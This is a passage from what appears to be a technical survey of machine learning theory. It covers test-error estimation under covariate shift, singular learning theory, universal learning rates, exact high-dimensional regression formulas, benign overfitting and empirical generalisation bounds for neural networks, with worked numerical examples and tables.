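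Xu and Tibshirani also predicted violent crime rates in US states from 42 demographic variables. When they split the records at random, all the methods estimated the test error well, with a mean squared discrepancy of about 0.006. When they instead trained on one group of states and tested on a dissimilar group, the discrepancy rose to 0.90 for cross-validation and to between 0.56 and 0.71 for the bootstrap. Using the target inputs helped, but the estimates were still far worse than under a random split. They point out that the relation between demographics and crime may differ between states, which would violate the covariate shift assumption.

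The bootstrap can't detect misspecification, because its simulated labels come from the fitted model. With infinite data, a line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1] leaves an error of 0.0056, which the bootstrap would treat as noise and predict again on [1, 2]. The true error there is about 240 times as high. As a warning, Xu and Tibshirani include logistic simulations that combine misspecification with covariate shift, in which none of the estimates came close to the true test error.

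*Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* (2015) explains why assuming a correct model is more dangerous under shift. Akaike-type criteria usually make this assumption and still work well in practice, because they include the training loss, which rises when the model fits badly. Under covariate shift, the training loss measures fit on the training inputs rather than the target inputs, so it no longer guards against a wrong model. Shimodaira's criterion restores this protection by weighting the loss, but when the training inputs lie in [0, 1] and the target inputs in [1, 2], there are no training losses from the target range to weight. An estimate for that target must rely on an assumption about how the curve continues.

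## Large-sample rates for singular models and for individual distributions

The Fisher-information formula for models of fixed size works only if the source data determine every parameter. Neural networks break this condition even without distribution shift, because many parameter settings give the same function. Singular learning theory handles such models by replacing the parameter count with a smaller number, the learning coefficient. Universal learning theory describes how fast the error falls on each distribution separately. Both can give limits far below the worst-case bounds, but neither specifies how many examples are enough.

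### Why the formula fails for networks

Suppose a network with one hidden unit predicts y as a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to its input near zero. If y is pure noise with variance 1, the best prediction is always zero. The network predicts zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, whatever the value of the other parameter. At a = 0 and b = 0.5, changing b has no effect on the predictions, so the row for b in the Fisher information matrix is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

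Larger networks have more of this redundancy. For example, if two hidden units have the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that near the parameters of a trained deep network, the matrix of second derivatives has a rank far below the number of parameters. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information is always invertible, and singular otherwise.

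### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian prediction. The learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters, multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives the observed data, and rescales the result into a posterior distribution. It then predicts with the posterior average of all the models. In Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, the expected excess risk under log loss for a correct model is approximately

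λ/n,

where λ is the learning coefficient. To define it, let K(w) be the excess risk of the parameters w. As ε shrinks, the prior probability that K(w) is at most ε falls like ε^λ, up to a power of ln(1/ε). In a regular model with k parameters, the settings with K(w) ≤ ε fill a small ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2, and λ/n equals the k/2n of maximum likelihood. In a singular model, λ is smaller than k/2 if the prior gives positive density to a best setting where the matrix of second derivatives has no inverse.

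*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches why λ determines the error. The argument has three steps.

1. After n examples, the data count heavily against parameters with K(w) much above 1/n. The rest have a prior probability of about n^(−λ), so the prior-averaged model gives the whole sample a probability about n^(−λ) times the true one.
2. The negative logarithm of the sample's probability is the free energy, F(n). On average it is about nS + λ ln n, where S is the lowest attainable log loss.
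3. The predicted probability of the next example is the probability of all n + 1 examples divided by that of the first n. Its expected log loss is therefore F(n + 1) − F(n), or about S + λ/n.

The third step is heuristic, because small terms left out of F(n) could affect such a small difference. Watanabe proves the limit under conditions that include the loss being analytic in the parameters.

### One hidden unit, worked through

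In the example with one hidden unit, let the prior be uniform, with a and b between −1 and 1, and let the inputs lie in the same range. Then tanh(bx) is within 24% of bx, so K lies between two constant multiples of a²b². Constant factors do not affect λ. The prior probability that a²b² is at most ε is

√ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε)),

so λ = 1/2. A regular model with K = a² + b² would have a probability of πε/4, so λ = 1. For ε = 0.0001, the two probabilities are 5.6% and 0.008%. Many more settings of the singular model are nearly perfect, and with 10,000 examples its expected excess risk is about 0.00005 instead of 0.0001.

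The learning coefficient also depends on the true function. If that function is 0.5·tanh(0.5x), only two parameter settings produce it, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The Fisher information is invertible at both, so λ is 1. The same network therefore learns the simpler function with half the error.

Watanabe checked the theory in a simulation with models of increasing size. For sizes 3 to 6, the predicted error λ/n ranged from 0.027 to 0.034, and the average measured errors were 3–5% higher. Doubling the size from 3 to 6 raised the predicted error by only 26%. Computing λ requires knowing the true distribution, so Watanabe also proposed a criterion called WAIC, which estimates the error from training losses alone. In the simulation, WAIC averaged about 10% below the measured error. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) explains that the Bayesian criterion for covariate shift described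 earlier generalises WAIC.

The value λ/n applies to Bayesian averaging, not to a single trained network. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) points out that maximum likelihood in a singular model also has an error proportional to 1/n, but with a constant that can be much larger than λ. For example, suppose a model picks one of 1,000 independent features and fits a coefficient to it, when no feature has any effect. Maximum likelihood picks the feature with the strongest chance correlation, and its expected excess risk is about 6/n. Bayesian averaging spreads its weight over many features and has an excess risk of 0.5/n.

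### Singular models under covariate shift

Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007) extended the analysis to shifted data in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*. Their main finding is that lower-order terms, negligible without shift, become important under shift.

A regular model shows how this can happen. Its free energy contains the constant ½ ln det I_S, where I_S is the source Fisher information. Without shift, this constant cancels in F(n + 1) − F(n) and leaves k/2n, where k is the number of parameters. If the extra example comes from the target, the average Fisher information moves slightly towards the target's I_T. The log-determinant term then changes by (Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) − k)/2n, and adding k/2n gives the Fisher-information formula for shifted data. In the earlier regression example with ten features, the trace was 109, of which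 99 comes from the change in the log-determinant term and 10 from the parameter count.

For singular models, λ alone also does not determine the target error. But if the model is correct and the density ratio never exceeds M, the target excess risk is at most M times the source excess risk, or about Mλ/n. This holds because a correct model's excess log loss cannot be negative at any input. In the earlier X-ray examples, M is 2.2 for the view alone (NIH to Stanford) but at least 1,800 for whole images (NIH to Mount Sinai).

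Yamazaki and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the target error and propose a version of the free energy for choosing a model under a particular shift. In a follow-up, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift*, Yamazaki and Watanabe (2007) report experiments that support the theory. They add that the model's basis function, the building block of its predictions, makes an important difference in some cases.

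### When Bayesian averaging does worse

Without overlap, Bayesian averaging can be much less accurate than ordinary training. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares it with maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which uses the single most probable parameter setting and resembles standard training with a penalty on large weights. One example is a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Averaging was over five percentage points more accurate than MAP on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

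Some inputs never vary in training. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. The posterior of each such weight is therefore the same as its prior, however many digits the learner sees. MAP training sets the weight to its most probable value under the prior, which is usually zero.

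If noise later brightens the pixel, the Bayesian average prediction changes but the MAP prediction does not, even though positive and negative weights are equally likely. Suppose a ReLU hidden unit receives only the value x of one corner pixel. With a normal prior of standard deviation α on the weight, the unit's average output is about 0.4α|x|, compared with zero for MAP. In a linear model, the positive and negative contributions would cancel, leaving the average prediction unchanged.

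These weights also add nothing to the learning coefficient λ, which depends only on source risk. A model can therefore have a small λ and predict well on the source partly because the source does not constrain some of its parameters.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that is constant in training. When they tested this on MNIST, noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected MAP. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

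Ensembles of ten separately trained MAP networks were robust because each member had small weights in the untested directions, so averaging alone does not explain the Bayesian networks' poor robustness. A prior that makes weights small wherever the training inputs vary little also improved the Bayesian networks considerably, though they still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the Bayesian networks were more accurate than MAP but less accurate than the ensembles. The experiments used fairly small networks because accurate sampling from the posterior takes a great deal of computation.

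### Whether the limit describes real networks

Supporters of singular learning theory argue that it predicts the error, whereas VC theory only caps it. A network that can fit random labels has a vacuous VC bound even when it learns a simple rule from clean data. The learning coefficient depends on the true relation, so it can distinguish the two situations. (The redundancy of parameters is not in itself an objection to VC theory, which counts labellings and ignores how many settings produce each one.)

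The theory also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Within any region of parameter space, the free energy is roughly n times the lowest loss plus λ ln n, and the posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple region has an excess loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10, while a complex region has no excess loss and a λ of 100. The posterior favours the simple region up to about 104,000 examples, then jumps to the complex one.

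However, this trade-off does not minimise the error at every sample size. The expected excess risk is about 0.01 + 10/n in the simple region and 100/n in the complex one, so the complex region already predicts better above about 9,000 examples. Watanabe likewise notes that the parameters with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

Critics object that real networks never get close to the infinite-data limit. The same problem can occur in a Bayesian linear regression with 100 independent features, where feature j has variance 4^(−j), the noise has variance 1, and the true coefficients come from a standard normal prior. This is a regular model, so λ = 50 and λ/n is 0.005 for 10,000 examples. But only the first six or seven features vary enough to affect the fit noticeably, and the average excess risk is about 0.0003, so λ/n is 16 times too high. It would become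 accurate only after the hundredth feature started to matter, at around 10⁶⁰ examples.

Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh can behave similarly, because their output is a sum of polynomials whose coefficients shrink quickly. Watanabe agrees that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. The objection is strong against using λ/n as a numerical prediction, but it does not rule out measuring an effective learning coefficient at the actual sample size, which critics also consider useful. That measurement describes the posterior, however, so applying it to networks trained by gradient descent, as most are, requires a further argument.

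### Three rates for individual distributions

Universal learning theory studies how fast the error can fall on every distribution when each distribution may have its own constants, which the theory does not calculate. Bousquet and colleagues prove that in the realisable setting, where the class can get arbitrarily close to zero error, every nontrivial class has one of three optimal rates. The best learner's expected error falls exponentially with the sample size n, falls in proportion to 1/n, or falls arbitrarily slowly. In the third case, for any learner and any rate, however slow, some distribution keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

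Every finite class of classifiers has the exponential rate. By the union bound, the probability that some imperfect classifier fits all n examples is at most the number of classifiers times (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the smallest nonzero error in the class.

Cutoff rules on a finite set show how this is compatible with a worst-case rate of 1/n. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to m, all equally likely, with the label "no" for the lower half and "yes" for the upper half. The learner answers "no" up to the largest "no" example it has seen and "yes" above that. Its mistakes are the "no" inputs above this example. The chance of missing at least g of them is (1 − g/m)ⁿ, so the expected error is

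(1/m) · Σ (1 − g/m)ⁿ, summed over g from 1 to m/2.

For any distribution and any true cutoff, the expected error is at most 1/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 examples, hide one at random and train the learner on the rest, it gets the hidden example wrong only if that example is the single largest "no". This happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

| Examples | Expected error, 1,000 inputs | Expected error, 100,000 inputs | Worst-case limit |
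|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0094 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.00058 | 0.00099 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000095 | 0.00010 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.0000058 | 0.000010 |

Each curve follows the worst-case limit until n is about as large as m, then falls exponentially. The worst case keeps its 1/n rate even for a fixed set of inputs, because the distribution can change with n. If the largest "no" input has probability 1/n, the expected error is at least about 0.37/n.

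With cutoffs on the whole real line, the error on a single distribution can stay near 1/n however large the sample size n is. One such distribution comes from a binary search for the cutoff in which coin tosses decide the answers. The first question has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. At every sample size, some question with a probability of about 1/n has probably not appeared, and the learner can only guess its answer. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) proves that whenever a class allows such an endless search, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/(33n) on some distribution, for infinitely many n. On a finite set the search must end, which is why the exponential rate is possible there.

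The exponential rate is possible even when the VC dimension is infinite. For example, the inputs can be divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, with the class containing every classifier that labels some points in a single block "yes" and all other points "no". The VC dimension is infinite because block size is unbounded, so no sample size guarantees a low error on every distribution. But the first "yes" example identifies the block, and the learner then has only finitely many labels to memorise. Its error therefore falls exponentially on each distribution, though this can take longer for larger blocks.

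### Rates for standard learning methods

Empirical risk minimisation does not always attain the best universal rate. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) find four possible rates for it in the realisable setting: the three above and ln(n)/n. When the class need not contain a perfect classifier, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* gives three possible rates for the excess risk: exponential, faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. These rates are consistent with the worst-case rate of 1/√n because the coin-toss distributions that produce the worst case change with the sample size.

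A method that is best for every fixed distribution can therefore be far from best in the worst case. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies this conflict for squared loss. With N models, empirical risk minimisation has an exponential universal rate but a worst-case excess risk of order √(ln N / n). Averaging several models' predictions can lower the worst case to order ln N / n, because the squared loss of an average prediction equals the average loss minus the variance of the predictions. But many averaging methods keep some weight on inferior models and lose the exponential rate. The paper proves that Q-aggregation achieves both rates for finite classes, and that a trade-off is unavoidable for countably infinite classes.

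### Why the constants give no sample size

An exponential guarantee has the form Ce^(−cn), where C and c depend on the distribution. For a finite class, c is about ε, the smallest positive error in the class. Estimating ε requires the probabilities of inputs that may be too rare to appear in the sample. If an input has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 examples will miss it 99% of the time. When that happens, the data cannot distinguish a perfect rule from one with an error of one in a million, or show whether the exponential phase has begun. The worst-case bound is higher, but calculating it requires no data.

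For a finite class, the exponential rate survives covariate shift if there is overlap, because a rule that is right on every possible source input is also right on every target input. But the unknown constants matter much more under shift. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose the largest "no" input is the only target input. The learner is wrong on the target until this input appears in the source sample, so its expected target error is 0.999ⁿ. With 1,000 examples, that is 37%, while the expected source error is 0.06%.

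## Exact error formulas when model size grows with the data

The large-sample approximation fails when a model has nearly as many parameters as there are training examples. For a few simple models, theorists can still calculate the error exactly, including the effect of a covariate shift. Their formulas show how much even the best possible uniform-convergence bound overestimates the true error, and why some shifts reduce the error.

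### Least squares with many inputs

Suppose that the label is a linear function of d inputs plus noise of variance σ², and that the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero. (In this section d is the number of inputs, not the VC dimension.) Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the source inputs and Σ* that of the target inputs. According to Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, least squares with n source examples has an expected excess squared error on the target of

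σ² · Tr(Σ*Σ⁻¹) / (n − d − 1), for n > d + 1.

Let X be the matrix of source inputs, with one row per example. For given inputs, the excess is σ²·Tr(Σ*(XᵀX)⁻¹). This is the closed form from Xu and Tibshirani's bootstrap without its noise term. For normally distributed inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over samples is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), which gives the formula above.

The Fisher-information formula has n in place of n − d − 1. The table compares the two formulas for 1,000 examples, σ² = 1 and no shift.

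| Inputs | Fixed-model formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 110 |

The difference arises because 1,000 examples are too few to estimate accurately how 500 inputs vary together. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample variance ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9 depending on the direction. These variances average 1, but the coefficient errors depend on their reciprocals, which average 2.

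In the proportional limit, with φ = d/n fixed, the excess without shift approaches σ²φ/(1 − φ), which is 1 for φ = 0.5. This limit is accurate even for small problems. The exact value is 1.02 with 50 inputs and 100 examples, and 1.11 with 10 inputs and 20 examples.

With more inputs than examples, infinitely many coefficient settings fit the data perfectly. A model with zero training error is called an interpolator, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest coefficient vector. If every input has variance 1 and the true coefficient vector has squared length b², its expected excess without shift is

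b²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1), for d > n + 1.

The first term is the part of the signal that the data leave undetermined, and the second is the effect of the noise. For b² = 5, σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples, the excess is 10.6 with 1,100 inputs and 3.5 with 2,000. The error peaks when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples and falls again as more inputs are added, a pattern known as double descent. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces exact formulas of this kind to work from 2018 onwards and uses them to explain when to merge datasets and when to average separately trained models.

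### Sudden drops in learning curves

Physicists had long used the same kind of limit, called the thermodynamic limit, to study systems with very many interacting particles. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues used it to build a rigorous theory of learning in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1996). One of their examples is a classifier that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of N inputs is positive, with each weight either +1 or −1. Another classifier of the same type generates the labels, and the input distribution is the same in every direction.

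The usual finite-class bound treats every classifier with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. Haussler and colleagues instead group the classifiers by their actual error. There are C(N, j) classifiers that differ from the true one in j weights, and each of them has the error ε_j = arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π. The expected number of wrong classifiers that fit all n examples is therefore

Σ C(N, j)·(1 − ε_j)ⁿ, summed over j from 1 to N.

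If n/N stays fixed as N grows, the number of classifiers in a group grows exponentially and the chance that a given one fits the data shrinks exponentially. When n exceeds 1.448N, the chance shrinks faster than the number grows in every group, so almost certainly only the true classifier fits the data. The bound on the error drops from about 25% just below that point to zero just above it.

For N = 10,000 the drop comes at 14,480 examples. The ordinary finite-class bound takes about 1.1 million examples to fall below the smallest positive error in the class, which is about 0.6%. The VC bound also needs a number of examples proportional to N^(3/2). Both bounds hold for any input distribution, so they cannot show the drop. A non-rigorous calculation from physics puts the true drop at 1.245N for a randomly chosen classifier that fits the data, and exhaustive computer searches for N up to 32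 agree with this. Beyond the drop, covariate shift is harmless because the learner has the true weights, which give the right label for every input.

Such curves can depend heavily on the true labelling. In another example, there are N yes-or-no inputs, each an independent coin toss, and a rule answers "yes" only if every input in a chosen subset is "yes". If the true rule always answers "yes", each example rules out about half of the remaining inputs, so about log₂N examples are enough, or about 10 for N = 1,000. The bound falls only gradually if the true rule always answers "no". The theory of Haussler and colleagues requires knowing the input distribution and applies only to finite classes.

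### The exact size of a uniform-convergence bound

Uniform-convergence bounds are loose partly because of their constants and partly because they also cover models that the learner never picks. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) separated these causes in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* by calculating the worst case exactly. They studied random-feature regression, which uses a one-hidden-layer network with fixed random hidden weights and trains only the output weights. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, with or without noise, and the training and test distributions are the same.

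They calculated three quantities:

- the largest gap between risk and empirical risk among all models whose squared norm is at most 1.5 times that of the smallest-norm interpolator, which is the lowest value any uniform-convergence bound for this class can have
- the highest risk of any interpolator in that class
- the risk of the smallest-norm interpolator itself.

The table shows how each changes with the sample size n for a fixed, large number of inputs and infinitely many hidden units. For noisy labels, the rates apply after subtracting the noise variance.

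| Quantity | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for all models in the class | n^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Bound for interpolators only | n^(−1) | Constant |
| Actual risk | n^(−2) | n^(−1) |

Without noise, increasing the data a hundredfold reduces the first bound by a factor of 10 and the actual risk by a factor of 10,000. With noise, the same increase makes the first bound ten times as large, while the actual excess risk falls by a factor of 100. Fitting noise requires large output weights, whose squared norm grows in proportion to n. The largest gap is roughly proportional to that squared norm divided by √n, so it grows like √n.

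Better constants therefore cannot fix a bound over this whole class. Restricting the class to interpolators keeps the bound finite, but under noise the bound still does not reflect the decline in excess risk. Shrinking the class to only the learned model would make the bound exact, but the bound would then just be that model's risk. Yang and colleagues inferred the rates from numerical evaluations of their formulas, which rest on two technical assumptions about random matrices that they expect to hold but did not prove.

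For linear regression with normal inputs, the restriction to interpolators can be enough. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a finite-sample bound under which, with high probability, every interpolator with a norm of at most B has a risk of at most about

B² · Tr(Σ) / n.

If the inputs have very many directions of small variance, the smallest-norm interpolator has a squared norm of about σ²n/Tr(Σ). Substituting this for B² in the bound gives σ², the lowest possible risk. The model fits the noise in its training labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign overfitting. The argument would fail with even an extra factor of 2 in the bound, because the bound would then allow a risk of 2σ² at every sample size.

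An earlier bound of this type had a factor of 200,000·(ln n)³. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduced it to 1 for normal inputs and extended the bound to models that do not interpolate. In its simplest form, and without terms that vanish for large samples, it is

√risk ≤ √(empirical risk) + Rademacher complexity.

A refined version agrees with the exact formula for least squares. With half as many inputs as examples and σ² = 1, the training error is about 0.5, and the risk R must satisfy √R ≤ √0.5 + √(0.5(R − 1)). The only solution is R = 2, which equals the noise variance of 1 plus the excess of 1 in the earlier table.

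But this agreement holds only in the limit. The finite-sample theorem also contains a correction factor, which can be as large as 1.33 at 10,000 examples when δ = 0.05. With that factor, the inequality allows values of R above 14. Even a bound with perfect leading constants can therefore be far too high at a realistic sample size.

Bounds on the worst interpolator also give little information about which interpolator a training method will find. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) proved that, for linear classifiers with few examples per input, all but an exponentially small share of the classifiers that fit the data have nearly the same error. In their numerical comparisons, gradient descent found classifiers with lower error than this typical error.

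### Which covariate shifts do harm

The least-squares formula shows which shifts raise the error. Tr(Σ*Σ⁻¹) is the sum of r/λ over the principal directions of the source inputs, where λ is the source variance and r the target variance along each direction. In the table's example, the source variance is 2 in a third of the directions and 0.5 in the rest, there are half as many input dimensions as examples, and σ² = 1. All four targets have an average variance of 1.

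| Target variance in the first third | Target variance in the rest | Target excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 (no shift) | 0.5 (no shift) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

A target distribution that varies mainly in the directions where the source inputs vary most is easier than the source, but an additive bound would still include a penalty for the shift.

Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift harder than another if it has at least as much total variance and consistently moves variance towards directions in which the source inputs vary less. They prove that harder shifts raise the error of random-feature regression when source and target have the same total variance and the label noise is low. For ReLU hidden units and inputs with an average variance of 1, "low" means a noise variance of at most 0.36. With more noise, an easier shift can give a higher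 error if the model is under-regularised, because the fitted noise may have its largest effect in the directions that the easier shift emphasises.

Many pairs of shifts have no such order, because one is worse in some directions and better in others. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct two shifts where changing the model's number of hidden units or activation function reverses which shift gives the larger target error.

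The exact approach also extends to classification. *Generalization Error of Generalized Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for calculating the error of logistic regression and related models when source and target inputs have different variances along the same principal directions.

### Why extra parameters help

Random-feature regression allows model size to vary while the data stay fixed. The next table applies the formulas of Tripuraneni and colleagues to the hardest shift in the previous table, with ReLU units, a noise variance of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1.

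| Hidden units per example | Source excess error | Target excess error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Infinitely many | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Both errors and the difference between them fall as the model grows. With about one hidden unit per example, the fit is extremely sensitive to the random hidden weights and to the noise, much as least squares is when d is close to n. Adding more units averages out this instability. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, for equal total variance and no penalty, once there are more hidden units than examples, neither the error nor the difference between the errors on a harder and an easier target ever rises with model size.

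The benefit is relative to smaller random-feature models. In this example, ordinary least squares on the original inputs has excess errors of 0.10 on the source and 0.18 on the target, slightly lower than those of the random-feature model with infinitely many units. The true relation is linear, so the hidden layer does not help.

In every row of the table,

target excess error ≈ 0.064 + 1.23 × source excess error.

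Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that target error is an exactly linear function of source error for models with more hidden units than examples and no penalty. If the total variance is unchanged, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. The linear relation resembles trends seen on real image benchmarks. In the theory, the target errors of two models would be enough to predict those of all the others, but the slope and intercept cannot be found from source errors alone. With fewer hidden units than examples, the relation is clearly curved.

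### Ridge penalties under shift

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a strength γ times the squared norm of the coefficients. Random-feature regression already contains a hidden penalty of this kind. With infinitely many units and equal total variance, the nonlinear part of the activation function has the same effect as a ridge penalty in linear regression. In the example above, this hidden penalty is too strong, so the best explicit γ is negative, about −0.066. Using it lowers the source excess error from 0.11 to 0.08 and the target excess error from 0.20 to 0.14. The best γ is the same for both because, in this limit, it does not depend on the shift.

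That is not true of ridge regression in general. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) worked out when the best penalty for linear ridge regression is positive or negative in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. Under covariate shift, the best penalty is positive if there are fewer inputs than examples, or if the true coefficients have no preferred direction. It can be negative when there are more inputs than examples. For instance, if there are twice as many inputs as examples and all inputs have the same source variance, the smallest-norm interpolator recovers only about half of the true coefficient vector. If the target inputs vary mostly along that vector, this shrinkage causes most of the target error, and a slightly negative penalty partly reverses it.

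Under concept shift, the best ridge penalty γ can be negative even when examples are plentiful. With unlimited data and inputs of variance 1, ridge regression divides every source coefficient by 1 + γ. If all true coefficients are twice as large on the target as on the source, the best penalty is γ = −0.5, which doubles the source coefficients.

Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty for the target, the limiting error never rises as the number of examples per input increases. Tuning for the target therefore removes the double-descent peak even under shift, but tuning on the source does not always remove it. When Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated the effect of choosing the penalty γ on the source, the target error under hard shifts still peaked as they added hidden units.

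### When overfitting stops being benign

An interpolator fits its training labels exactly, including their noise. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, a few major directions that contain all the signal, and a million minor directions with the same tiny variance. The smallest-norm interpolator spreads the fitted noise over the minor directions. On source inputs, this adds only about 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 times the noise variance to the error, because a new input is nearly orthogonal to the part of the weight vector that fits the noise.

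The error added by the stored noise depends on the total target variance in the minor directions. If the target variance is 1,000 times as large in every minor direction, the same stored noise adds as much error as the label noise itself, but if it is 1,000 times as large in only one of them, the added error rises by 0.1% on average.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a finite-sample version of this result for ridge regression and smallest-norm interpolation. It allows any target covariance and does not require normal inputs. If the target's total variance in the minor directions is similar to or smaller than the source's, and the shift in the major directions is limited, the excess risk falls at the same rate as without shift. When there are no minor directions, the bound reduces to the Fisher-information bound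 of Ge and colleagues for linear regression.

When the target inputs vary a lot in the minor directions, Tang and colleagues construct cases where the excess risk of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which first discards all but the major directions of the source inputs, still achieves a rate of 1/n in these cases if the signal lies mainly in the major directions. This method gives up overfitting altogether, but the source data can only weakly support its assumption about the signal because the source inputs hardly vary in the discarded directions.

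### What the exact formulas require

The formulas for random-feature regression describe a limit in which a model can learn only linear relations. With 500 input variables there are 125,250 squares and pairwise products, and a few thousand examples cannot determine a separate coefficient for each. Any nonlinear part of the true relation therefore acts like extra label noise. The formulas leave out much of what trained networks do, since those networks can also adjust their hidden weights to find nonlinear patterns.

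Most of the results also assume normally distributed inputs. Patil and colleagues relax this to bounds on certain averages, but they still require the inputs to be linear combinations of independent variables. The size of the problem seems to be a less serious obstacle, since simulations by Tripuraneni and colleagues with 512 inputs agreed well with the limiting formulas.

In practice, the required covariances and noise level are often unknown. For least squares with more examples than features, Xu and Tibshirani's closed form requires only the source and target inputs and an estimate of σ² from the training errors. An interpolator's training errors are all zero, so they can't be used to estimate σ². Its excess error also depends on how the unknown true coefficients align with the target inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues average over random coefficients with no preferred direction, but real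 coefficients may have one.

Exact results for concept shift are rarer. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, found only two earlier articles on random-feature ridge regression under any distribution shift. It argues that concept shift is at least as important as covariate shift, citing evidence that missing variables and hidden confounders can make concept shift the more common of the two in tabular data.

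For least squares, if one true coefficient changes by Δ and its input has a target variance of r, the expected target excess rises by Δ²r at every sample size. A change of 0.1 adds 0.01 when r is 1, but 10 when r is 1,000. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) finds a similar effect for interpolators when one direction has much more variance than the others. Without shift, a larger variance in that direction can make overfitting less harmful, but if the label's dependence on that direction changes between source and target, the error grows without limit as the variance increases.

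## Experiments that compute bounds for trained networks

Researchers can calculate a bound for a trained network and compare it with the network's error on fresh data from the same distribution. The classical bounds are vacuous for large networks, and some bounds based on the size of the weights rise as the training set grows. Since 2017, other methods have given non-vacuous bounds, including for language models, but most apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network. A held-out test set gives a much tighter bound on the error.

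### Learning curves and random labels

Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, trained small networks on simple functions and compared their average error with the VC bound, which falls roughly like 1/n when some model in the class makes no errors. The error fell exponentially for some functions, much faster than the bound, and like 1/n for others, with a constant closely related to the one in the bound.

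The VC bound gives no guide for large modern networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, although random labels contain nothing that could help with new images. With the true labels, the same kind of network predicted well on new images. Because these networks can fit random labels, Rademacher complexity gives a vacuous bound in both cases. The class of networks was also the same in both cases, so an explanation of the difference has to involve the labels or the training method.

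### Bounds that grow with the training set

Many researchers responded by replacing the number of weights in the bound with the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on the MNIST digits. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 by gradient descent on one example at a time. They stopped training once the correct digit's score exceeded every other digit's by at least 10 on 99% of the training images.

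The test error fell like n^(−0.43) as the training set size n grew, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by a factor of about 2.7 and increased the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. Even the old bounds based on parameter counts fall as n grows, although they start from a huge value.

Apart from factors that stay fixed in the experiment, the bounds have the form

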